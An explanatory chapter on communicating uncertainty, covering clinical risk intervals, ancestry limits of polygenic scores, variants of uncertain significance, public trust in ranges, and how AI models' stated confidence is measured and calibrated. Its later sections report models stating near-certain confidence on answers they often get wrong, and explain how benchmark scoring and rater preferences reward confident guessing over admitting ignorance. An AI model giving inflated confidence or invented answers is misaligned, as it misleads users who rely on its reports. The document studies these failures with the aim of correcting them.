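The simplest source of uncertainty in a probability is a small sample. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, built the same model twice to predict who would die within 30 days of a heart attack. One version used 40,830 patients and the other used 500 of them, including only 35 who had died. The researchers then used bootstrapping to measure how much the predictions varied, drawing thousands of random samples from each set of patients and rebuilding the model each time. With the small model, one patient's estimated risk was 24%, but the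 95% interval ran from about 8% to 58%, which a doctor could not have guessed from the 24% alone.

A person may also differ from the people in the study. Riley and colleagues describe a model that predicted which cancer patients would need urgent care after starting chemotherapy. Its predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups.

Different models can also give different risk estimates for the same person. "Heart age" calculators convert someone's risk of heart disease into an age. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues report in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* that the same person can get a heart age above or below her real age, depending on which model the calculator uses.

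An interval usually covers only the uncertainty that comes from sample size. Riley and colleagues show one check of a breast cancer model in which women with a predicted 20% risk of recurrence had an actual risk of about 25% to 45%. A larger original study could have produced a narrow interval around 20% that still missed the actual risk.

### Polygenic scores and ancestry

Polygenic scores have this problem on a large scale. Many of the variants in a score are only markers, which people tend to inherit together with a variant that causes disease. The markers that accompany a causal variant differ between populations, so a score built on data from Europeans can be much less accurate in other populations.

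The body mass index score described earlier explained 17.6% of the variation among Europeans, so knowing a European's score narrows the spread of their likely body mass index by about 9% (1 − √0.824). For a rural Ugandan, it narrows the spread by only 1%.

A mismatched score tends to exaggerate both increases and decreases in risk. Suppose a high score doubles risk and a low score halves it among Europeans, but the score's effect is half as strong (on a logarithmic scale) in another population. In that population, a high score multiplies risk by about 1.4 and a low one by about 0.7. If the average ten-year risk is 1%, a report based on European data would list a high scorer's risk as 2% when it is about 1.4%, and a low scorer's as 0.5% when it is about 0.7%.

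David and Palaniappan (2024), in *Navigating Polygenic Risk Scores in Primary Care*, write that researchers first validated these scores only in people of European ancestry, but that newer studies include millions of people from more varied backgrounds. Some scores have now been validated separately for several ancestral groups, so it is more important for a report to name the groups in which the laboratory checked its score.

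David and Palaniappan imagine a 45-year-old South Asian woman, adopted at birth, who gets a "typical" result for breast cancer from a consumer test. She can't tell from the word "typical" whether anyone tested the score on South Asian women. If nobody did, the laboratory should say so in its report and consider not giving her a number.

### Variants of uncertain significance

When a laboratory finds a change in a gene but can't tell whether it is harmful, geneticists call it a *variant of uncertain significance* (VUS). *Understanding of BRCA VUS genetic results by breast cancer specialists* (Eccles, Copson and colleagues) describes a 2008 classification in which the label covers any variant with a 5% to 95% probability of being harmful.

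A woman whose variant is at the bottom of that range and one whose variant is at the top would receive the same three-word result, but their lifetime risks of breast cancer would be about 15% and 67%. These figures use the lifetime risks assumed for Anna's family (70% for BRCA carriers and 12% for other women).

These results are also more common among African Americans. Eccles and colleagues cite rates of 5–6% among people of European ancestry tested in the United States and up to 21% among African Americans. Laboratories have seen fewer African American genomes, so they more often find variants in African American patients that they can't interpret.

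Guidelines tell doctors not to base treatment on a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), but many do. *Gaps in Incorporating Germline Genetic Testing Into Treatment Decision-Making* (2017) reports a survey of American breast cancer patients and their surgeons. Of the surgeons who treated fewer breast cancer patients, 50% said they managed a BRCA VUS the same way as a harmful BRCA mutation, compared with 24% of those who treated more.

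British specialists tended to err in the other direction. Eccles and colleagues showed 155 of them two real laboratory reports, each for a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). The first included some advice on what to do, and 84% interpreted it correctly. The second described the variant's significance as "unknown" and gave no guidance. Only 46% interpreted that one correctly, 23% took it to mean that the patient had no harmful mutation, and the rest didn't know. Nobody mistook either variant for a harmful one. Only the first patient had a family history of cancer, so the missing advice may not explain the whole drop. Fewer than a quarter of the specialists who were contacted replied, and those who did may have been more interested in genetics than most.

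Some patients mistake a VUS for a harmful result, and others mistake it for a negative one. *Communication about genetic testing with breast and ovarian cancer patients* describes 17 people with a VUS, 77% of whom interpreted it as harmful even though they remembered being told it was uninformative. Half of those who interpreted it as harmful had risk-reducing surgery within a year. Several of the patients with a VUS described earlier thought their test was negative.

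Treating a VUS as negative is usually the safer error, since a VUS shouldn't change a patient's care. But this error does harm if she also stops thinking about her family history. *Consumer Experiences and Perceptions of Genetic Counseling in Provider‐Mediated Genetic Testing* reports that many people with a negative result or a VUS thought they didn't need genetic counselling. Yet most of the interviewees with a VUS had a family history of cancer or heart disease.

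The number of operations that result from misread variants is harder to estimate. In the American survey, 51% of average-risk breast cancer patients with a VUS had both breasts removed, compared with 85% of those with a harmful mutation. Some of the 51% may have wanted the operation whatever their test showed, so the relevant figure is the excess over the rate among similar women with negative results.

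Family history can also justify more caution than the VUS does. *Clinical Decision-Making in Patients with Variant of Uncertain Significance*, by Welsh, Hoskin and colleagues, looked at 20 Mayo Clinic patients who had a BRCA VUS but had never had cancer. Sixteen had a mother or sister with breast cancer, and their median lifetime risk was 27%. *Occurrence of variants of unknown clinical significance in genetic testing* cites studies in which a VUS did not lead to excessive surgery when patients had genetic counselling. In the American survey, only about half the patients had discussed their results with a counsellor.

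### When the laboratory changes its mind

Most uncertain variants that laboratories later reclassify turn out to be harmless. In *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry*, a study of patients at risk for breast cancer, only 8% of reclassifications were upgrades to harmful or probably harmful. Giving a patient this figure is much more useful than telling her the variant is "uncertain", which she could easily take to mean fifty-fifty. The figure may be different for variants that laboratories haven't reclassified yet, because those could be harder to classify.

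How often genetic variants are reclassified depends on whether anyone re-examines them. *Variant of Uncertain Significance Patterns among Patients with Early-Onset Colorectal Cancer* covers 3,980 people, 634 of whom had 720 variants of uncertain significance between them. A review in 2024 reclassified 332 of the 720, or 46%. Thirty patients learned that their variant was harmful or probably harmful, and 26 of them had no other known harmful variant in the genes tested. By contrast, *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS* reports that 96.7% of variants kept their classification. Most of them had appeared only once during the study, so the laboratories never had occasion to re-examine them.

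Even when a laboratory changes a classification, the patient may not hear about it. In a national survey of prenatal care professionals, *Attitudes toward uncertain results from prenatal exome sequencing*, 65% said they would reanalyse a result if a variant was reclassified years later, but only 21% would contact the patient again. Some 43% thought neither the laboratory nor the clinician was responsible for reanalysing the result or contacting the patient.

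*The Development and Evaluation of Novel Patient Educational Material* (Cragun, Dean and colleagues, 2024) presents material explaining that a variant of uncertain significance should not change a patient's care, but that patients should still tell relatives about any cancer in the family. A laboratory could add what is likely to happen next: "We found a change in your BRCA2 gene. Nobody knows yet whether it raises the risk of cancer. Most changes like this turn out to be harmless. Until we know more, your care should depend on your own health and your family history. Please ask us in two years whether we have learned anything new."

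### What readers make of a range

Many experts fear that people will stop trusting a number if they learn that it is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth experiment on the BBC News website.

In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives their average ratings.

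| What people read | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced the number. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, either alone or with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those who saw the range thought the figure less certain but trusted it about as much as those who didn't.

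This is good evidence that a range reduces trust very little, but weaker evidence that a verbal warning reduces it more, because the warning gave no indication of how large the error might be. The unemployment range was only about 5% either side of the estimate, and someone who read "somewhat higher or lower" could reasonably have imagined more. Van der Bles and colleagues also point out that people who had never considered that a number might be uncertain have good reason to trust it a little less, so a fall in trust isn't necessarily a mistake.

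In the second experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range, but this did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. This result is more worrying for anyone writing a medical report. If patients react the same way, "between 18% and 22%" and "between 10% and 35%" will seem about equally firm to them, even though the width is meant to show how uncertain the estimate is. A writer may have to add that the estimate is rough.

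How the uncertainty was worded also mattered. Adding "estimated" before a number didn't make it seem less certain. In the third experiment, writing "±99,000" lowered trust in the number, as did giving the range without the estimate. Giving the estimate with both ends of the range had no significant effect on trust.

None of these numbers was about the reader's own body, and people may find uncertainty more upsetting when the number is their own risk of cancer. In *Communication of Uncertainty Regarding Individualized Cancer Risk Estimates*, Han, Klein and colleagues (2011) gave adults aged 40 and over a hypothetical estimate of their risk of colorectal cancer, with or without an interval. In the first of two experiments, with 240 people, the interval made people worry more, especially when it appeared in text instead of a picture and among people who were less optimistic by nature.

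Other studies have had mixed results on whether a range makes a risk seem larger. Ancker and colleagues found 12 comparisons of a single figure with a range or something similar. In five, the version that showed uncertainty made the risk seem larger or more worrying, and the other seven showed no difference. If a range does make a risk seem larger, it is probably because some readers pay more attention to the top of it.

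People also differ in how they judge someone who gives a range. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants in several older studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as the opposite. In small focus groups about mammography, a range confused women with less education and made them trust the information less, while more educated women mostly wanted to see it.

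Readers can also mistake what a range describes. Suppose that 400 people take a blood pressure drug and their pressure falls by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The 95% interval for the average is about 4 to 6. Individual results vary much more. About 95% of patients have a change between a fall of 25 points and a rise of 15, and about three in ten see no fall. Someone who takes the interval for the average as the range of individual results will wrongly think that the drug works for practically everyone. Larger trials give narrower intervals, so this mistake is worst for drugs that have been tested on the most people.

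### Why one outcome settles little

A patient told she has a 20% risk of a disease can't find out whether that estimate was accurate by waiting to see if she gets it. If she does, she may feel that her doctor misled her, but one in five people with an accurate 20% estimate get the disease. Similarly, a forecaster who makes five independent, perfectly calibrated 70% predictions has an 83% chance of seeing at least one fail (1 − 0.7⁵).

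A single outcome is still some evidence about which forecast was better, and its strength depends on how confident the forecasts were. If one doctor gives a patient a 20% chance of falling ill and another gives 40%, and the patient falls ill, the outcome favours the second doctor's estimate by only two to one. In 2016, FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 28% chance of losing and the Princeton Election Consortium gave her a 1% chance, so her loss favoured FiveThirtyEight's forecast by 28 to one.

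Even ten forecasts are too few to judge a forecaster who often says 70%. If she is calibrated, between four and ten of the events will usually happen, but a count in that range would also be common if each event had only a 50% chance. With 100 forecasts, the usual ranges don't overlap. Between 61 and 79 events would usually happen if she is calibrated, compared with 40 to 60 if each had a 50% chance.

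People may also misread a revised probability. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people took a revision as the start of a trend, so they expected one increase to be followed by another. If a laboratory raises a woman's risk from 20% to 25% because of a new study, she may expect it to rise to 30%. But if the laboratory had good reason to expect a further rise, the 25% should already include it. The letter should explain that her estimate rose because of new evidence, not because her body has changed.

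### Whether to show the range

Riley and colleagues want everyone who builds a risk model to calculate how uncertain its predictions are. Regulators and doctors could then see when the predictions are too uncertain to use, either at all or for a particular group of patients. One member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and wrote, "I now wonder how reliable that figure could possibly have been." This person thought that a range might have led to different treatment.

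However, Riley and colleagues don't recommend showing the range to every patient. A single probability is already hard to understand, and the range may add worry without helping anyone decide. Bonner and colleagues warn that it can also make people less likely to choose the option with less certain evidence. Patients could reject a newer treatment because fewer people have tried it, even if its expected results are better.

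In 2021, Bonner and colleagues helped write decision aid standards that advise caution about ranges, because nobody has established the best way to show them. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues reached the same view in 2025 and called for more research.

In the meantime, a doctor can ask whether any figure within the range would change what the patient does. Suppose the woman with an estimated risk of 20%, and a range of 10% to 35%, would take a preventive drug at any risk above 5%. She would take it at every figure in the range, so the doctor can leave out the range unless she asks for it. If she would take the drug only above 15%, she needs to know that her risk may well be lower than that.

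The same uncertainty can affect one patient's decision but not another's. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man whose estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he were 85 and in poor health, he might decide against a biopsy even if the true risk were 10%. If he were 40 and healthy, he might want another test before deciding.

When the range does matter, the experiments suggest giving the best estimate first, then both ends of the range as numbers. The second woman's doctor could write: "Our best estimate is that 20 of 100 people like you will get this disease in the next ten years. This is rough because researchers have studied few people like you. The true number could be as low as 10 or as high as 35. A second test would give us a better estimate, and you can safely wait for it before deciding about the drug."

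## Getting an AI system's confidence to match its accuracy

The chatbot that told a pregnant woman it was "90% confident" about her hay fever tablets had no study of 100 similar women to draw on. A language model learns to predict text, and its "90%" may be just more predicted text. Researchers have three main ways to get a confidence figure from a model, and these can give very different figures for the same answer. Researchers can correct any of these figures by testing the model on questions with known answers, and they can also change the training that makes models overconfident.

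### Three ways to get a number

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of "B". For a longer answer, she can multiply the probabilities of all its tokens. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the product is 0.43. Long answers get tiny products even when they are right, so researchers often correct for length, as Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do:

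confidence = exp((1/*n*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ the probability of each. This is the geometric mean, which is 0.76 in the example.

Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to write those particular words, which isn't quite the same as how likely the answer is to be true. A model might give nearly all its probability to answers meaning that the tablets are safe, but split it evenly between "Yes" and "They're safe", so each wording would get only about 50%. Companies also often keep these probabilities private.

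The second method is to ask the model how confident it is, either with the original question or in a follow-up. This *verbalised confidence* works with any chatbot. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its reply, and it may have learned to sound confident regardless of how often it is right.

The third method is to ask the same question several times. Models choose tokens partly at random, so their answers can vary. If eight of ten replies mean the same thing, that answer gets a confidence of 80%. This measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 100% for a wrong answer. The method also takes several times as much computation as asking once.

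*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement, using the same 99 trivia questions for DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), for which zero is perfect, and the AUC, for which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Source of the confidence figure | DeepSeek Flash: ECE | DeepSeek Flash: AUC | Claude Sonnet 5: ECE | Claude Sonnet 5: AUC |
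|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 2.9 points | 0.96 | 4.8 points | 0.94 |
| Stated in a follow-up | 13.3 points | 0.92 | 7.5 points | 0.96 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 6.4 points | 0.77 | 14.4 points | 0.79 |

Agreement was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek made nine mistakes, and for four of them, all three extra answers repeated the mistake. The same happened with two of Sonnet's eight. With only 17 mistakes in total, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

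A model's stated confidence also depends on how the question is worded. Meyer and colleagues asked the models about the same answers again, using two other phrasings with the same meaning. The stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed the 80% mark. If a company displayed only answers with confidence above 80%, the phrasing of the prompt would determine whether some answers appeared.

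### Correcting the number with held-out questions

If the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time, its developer can display 75% instead. To measure the model's accuracy at each confidence level, the developer tests it on *held-out* questions, which have known answers and were not used to train it. The developer records the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right, then fits a rule that converts confidence into the expected rate of correct answers. The developer then applies this rule to the model's confidence on new questions.

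A common rule is Platt scaling, which works on the logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds = *w* × old log-odds + *b*

The developer chooses *w* and *b* to fit the held-out results. Setting *w* to 0.5 and *b* to 0, for example, halves the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. Odds of 9 to 1 (90%) then become 3 to 1 (75%), and odds of 99 to 1 (99%) become about 10 to 1 (91%).

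This correction can fix overconfidence, but as long as *w* is positive, it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the AUC doesn't change. A model that gives every answer 98% will still give every answer the same figure, only lower. How well the correction works also depends on how closely the held-out questions match the ones people ask.

### How well stated confidence tracked accuracy in 2026

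Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave leading models two tasks of different difficulty. One was a quiz about reading charts. The other had 41 questions about invented financial documents, most of which required linking facts from several files. Each model answered the document questions three times. These are the results for two of the models when they had only the relevant documents:

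| | Chart quiz: stated | Chart quiz: right | Documents: stated | Documents: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 98% | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89% | 97% | 92% | 89% |

GPT-5.6-sol's confidence closely matched its accuracy on the quiz, but it stayed at 98% on the harder document task. Fable 5's confidence was closer to its accuracy on the documents, though the model was slightly more confident there than on the quiz. Recalibrating both models on the quiz would have left GPT-5.6-sol badly overconfident about the documents and made Fable 5 more overconfident about them.

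Fable 5's stated confidence gave some indication of which answers were right. It was right 95% of the time when it stated 90% or more, but 13 times out of 20 when it stated between 80% and 89%. GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, which would have given a user little help in deciding which ones to check.

Some of this overconfidence comes from correct answers being marked wrong. Sánchez's automatic marker rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". When the six models had to find the relevant documents among many others, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a confidence of 80% or more. Under provisional re-marking, this fell to about half. Meyer and colleagues had the same problem. After they checked the marking by hand, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91% and Sonnet's from 88% to 92%. However, they rechecked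 only the answers marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answers marked right.

Small models can do far worse. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited models small enough to run on a single modest graphics processor. On difficult exam questions with ten options each, the five main models were right between 16% and 29% of the time, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher. Their token probabilities were closer to their accuracy, at 25 to 60 points below their stated confidence. For Llama-3.2-3B, the ECE was 9 points with token probabilities and 63 with stated confidence. But Gemma-3-4B's token probabilities were also unreliable, with an ECE of 50 points. On easier tests, stated confidence was often no worse than token probabilities. These are weak models, so their results are little evidence of how leading models behave.

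One small model, Qwen3-4B, wrongly expressed certainty most often when it had to give a number. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) tested it on short puzzles in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*. In one puzzle, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. The model should express uncertainty when asked whether the pencil is in the blue box. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it could use words like "might", 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

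That is a problem because readers interpret numbers more accurately than words. But the numerical test was strange because the model had to give its rating without first writing an answer, so a 5 might have meant that it was certain nobody could tell where the pencil was. Meyer and colleagues' larger models did well when they gave a number alongside an answer.

Mazzaccara and colleagues also found 20 internal features that pushed the model towards words like "might". When they strengthened these features, the model corrected its wording in 32 of 34 answers that had sounded wrongly certain, but only one of 241 wrongly certain numerical ratings. So at least in this model, the ratings seem to depend partly on something other than what produces words like "might".

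### How often models guess

A model that doesn't know an answer can also say so. In March 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review tested whether chatbots could identify news articles from excerpts. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, but hedged in only 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer.

The firm Artificial Analysis now tracks this behaviour with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original set of 6,000 questions, which covers 42 topics in areas such as health and law. The firm publishes a "hallucination rate":

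Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rate on the version launched in October 2026 is 4%, which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon achieved at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

A model can have a high hallucination rate without giving many wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered. That makes its hallucination rate roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort can't have got more than about two-thirds of the questions right, or its net score would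 have been among the top three.

Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Carbon gets 65 of 100 questions right, it gets only one or two wrong. Fable 5.2 is better if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but Carbon is better if a wrong answer does twice that much harm (about 62 points against 55). The rate alone can make a model that knows very little look good. The third-lowest rate, 8%, is from LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably declines most of the questions.

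Models have improved a great deal on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best model's net score was only slightly above zero. Fable 5.2 scores 67 on a version from which the firm has removed the easiest questions.

### Why training can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compares language models to students taking an exam. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess then never scores lower than "I don't know", however unsure the student is. Even a student with a 1% chance of being right expects 0.01 points from guessing and zero from saying "I don't know".

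Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests of language models. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 questions without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 30, while the second guesses and gets three of them right. The second model scores higher, 73 to 70, despite giving 27 wrong answers. Developers who want a high ranking will tend to choose the model that guesses.

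Some errors arise earlier, when a model first learns from a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model that has had only this first training will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Such a model can still be well calibrated. GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before its later training, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards.

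Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can also encourage made-up answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A plausible invented answer can then earn a model a higher reward than "I don't know."

Kalai and colleagues want the standard tests to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If the instructions are to answer only when more than *t* confident, the penalty for a wrong answer should be *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 90% the penalty is nine points, which gives the same break-even confidence as the trivia game that measured people's reliance. With a penalty of only one point, the guesser in the example falls from 73 to 46 (73 − 27), while the honest model stays at 70.

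They support this proposal with mathematics and their survey of tests. An experiment that trained the same model under both marking schemes would make it more convincing. But the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 at least shows that leading models don't all have to guess at the same rate.

### Scoring rules that reward an honest number

A penalty can make a model decline when it should, but it doesn't reward an accurate percentage. Developers can reward accuracy with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best average score to someone who states exactly what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower scores are better.

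Suppose that a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 70%, its expected penalty is:

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

If the AI system states 100%, it has no penalty 70% of the time and the full penalty of 1 the other 30%, so its expected penalty is 0.30. Stating either 50% or 90% gives an expected penalty of 0.25.

Squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome is essential. If the penalty were the plain difference, then for an event that happens 70% of the time, the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%. A model trained on that rule would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

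ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to test 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions were impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would score about 0.188. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, but five models scored worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one volunteer can't stand for people in general.

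These scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% scores 0.09, while one that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% scores 0.21. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a better score because it is right more often. A developer who wants to check whether a model's stated percentages match its accuracy should also look at the ECE.

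### What developers ask of their models

Developers have written rules on expressing uncertainty. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge when it is uncertain and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Both companies revise these documents.

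OpenAI's ranking orders the outcomes from best to worst but doesn't specify how much better each is than the next, and a model's best policy depends on those gaps. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 2 points, a hedged right answer 1, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −4. A model should then answer confidently if its chance of being right is above 75%, hedge between 50% and 75%, and decline below 50%. If a confident wrong answer were worth −2 instead, hedging would never be the best choice. A model also needs an accurate estimate of its own chance of being right to follow such a ranking well.

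### Training a model through its reader

A single percentage can't show how confident a model is in each claim of a long answer. For such answers, Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model *linguistically calibrated* if people who read its text can then make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

In their main example, a model writes a clinical note about a patient. A doctor reads it and later has to decide what the patient has. She gives each possible condition a probability, and the model earns a reward based on the one she gave to the true condition:

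Reward = log *f*(*x*, *z*)ᵧ

Here *z* is the model's text, *x* is the question, *f* turns them into the reader's forecast, and *y* is the true answer. The logarithm is another proper scoring rule, and higher scores are better.

Suppose that among patients like this one, 60% have condition A and 40% have condition B. If the note leads the doctor to the same probabilities, the average reward is −0.67. If a more confident note leads her to put 95% on A, the average falls to −1.23, because the penalty is severe whenever the patient has B. The model therefore earns the highest average reward by conveying the real uncertainty, in whatever words lead the doctor to the right forecast.

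Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in two steps. They used another language model to turn trivia questions into requests for a paragraph on each question's topic.

1. The model wrote many paragraphs for each request. Another language model then summarised them in a single paragraph, with a level of confidence for each claim based on how many of the originals contained it. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, the summary might give that answer 90% confidence. Band and colleagues trained Llama to write such summaries directly, so that it learned to put its own consistency into words.
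2. The model then practised by reinforcement learning. It wrote a paragraph, and an artificial reader forecast the answer to the original trivia question. This reader consisted of two more language models, one to list the possible answers in the paragraph and one to give each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, minus a penalty if the probabilities didn't add up to 1. A second penalty kept the model from drifting too far from what it had learned in the first step.

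They compared the result with a version of Llama trained by reinforcement learning for accuracy alone. Readers of the linguistically calibrated model made much better calibrated forecasts, and their top answers were right at least as often. This held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions, which the training hadn't covered. The second training step improved both calibration and accuracy. GPT-4 was far more accurate, but its readers' forecasts were no better calibrated than those of people reading the smaller, linguistically calibrated model.

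The forecasts of the trained model's readers covered a wide range of probabilities, and answers at each level were right about as often as forecast. So the model wasn't just giving every claim its average accuracy, like the forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every morning.

The model also wrote biographies of 500 people, a task it had not been trained on, and its claims were more accurate and better calibrated than those of the comparison model. Band and colleagues attribute some of the accuracy to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. Hedging didn't always help the reader. In a biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula 1 car designer, the model expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, but he was born in South Africa.

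### What the guarantee assumes about the reader

Calibrated forecasts let people predict the consequences of their decisions. Suppose that treating a patient only for condition A does no harm if she has A but 10 units of harm if she has B, and that treating her for both does 3 units of harm in either case. A doctor who correctly puts 60% on A expects 4 units of harm from treating only for A, so she treats for both. If the note makes the doctor 95% sure of A, she expects only 0.5 units and treats only for A, but her patients will suffer 4 units on average. Band and colleagues draw on a proof that calibrated forecasts give people correct estimates of such averages.

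The guarantee applies only to the reader assumed in the definition. If a real reader interprets the text differently, her forecasts may be badly calibrated even if the model passed every test. Many people discount the percentages they read, as they did with the election forecasts. If a model was trained for a reader who takes percentages literally, its training would not account for this.

The experiments also made the reader's task unusually simple. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer, whereas a doctor would combine the note with her own examination. Many of the model's statements were explicit percentages, which need little interpretation. The tests checked calibration only for the answer the reader rated most likely, while the strongest form of the guarantee requires the whole forecast to be calibrated.

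Words are harder to control than percentages. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. They also found that five commercial models hedged differently depending on the subject and the conversation, and that calibration errors reached 44%. In some cases, a model used confident phrases more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

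Yeh and colleagues' method represents a phrase like "I believe" as a spread of probabilities rather than a single one, because different readers might infer different probabilities from it. Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds and corrects that estimate by Platt scaling. It then looks up hedging phrases that match the corrected estimate and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. The original model needs no retraining, so a company could add this to a model it can't modify. In tests with five openly available models, the method reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions like those used to fit the correction.

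However, language models rather than people rated the hedging phrases. A phrase that a model rates at 70% could mean 50% to a pregnant woman worried about her tablets. To find out how people interpret the phrases, researchers would have to show them the rewritten answers and ask for forecasts, as Band and colleagues did with their trivia paragraphs.

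## How people respond when an AI system states its confidence

A developer can measure a model's confidence accurately and still fail to communicate it to users. People react to hedges, percentages and coloured words in ways that are hard to predict. They also react to features that nobody intended as signals, such as the length of an answer.

Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a user accepts 90% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. She therefore accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If the developer adds hedges and she now accepts only 70% of each, she avoids four wrong answers but loses 16 right ones. If the hedges instead lead her to accept 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, she avoids ten wrong answers and loses only four right ones.

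She accepts fewer answers in both cases, so researchers have to count the right and wrong answers that people accept separately.

### Longer answers seem more reliable

Steyvers and colleagues ran two main experiments, with 301 Americans in all. In the first, people read the models' ordinary explanations and overestimated how often the answers were right. In the second, 179 people each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers had each model explain its answers in nine ways, combining three levels of certainty ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure") with three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest versions were about nine words long and gave only the answer and the level of certainty.

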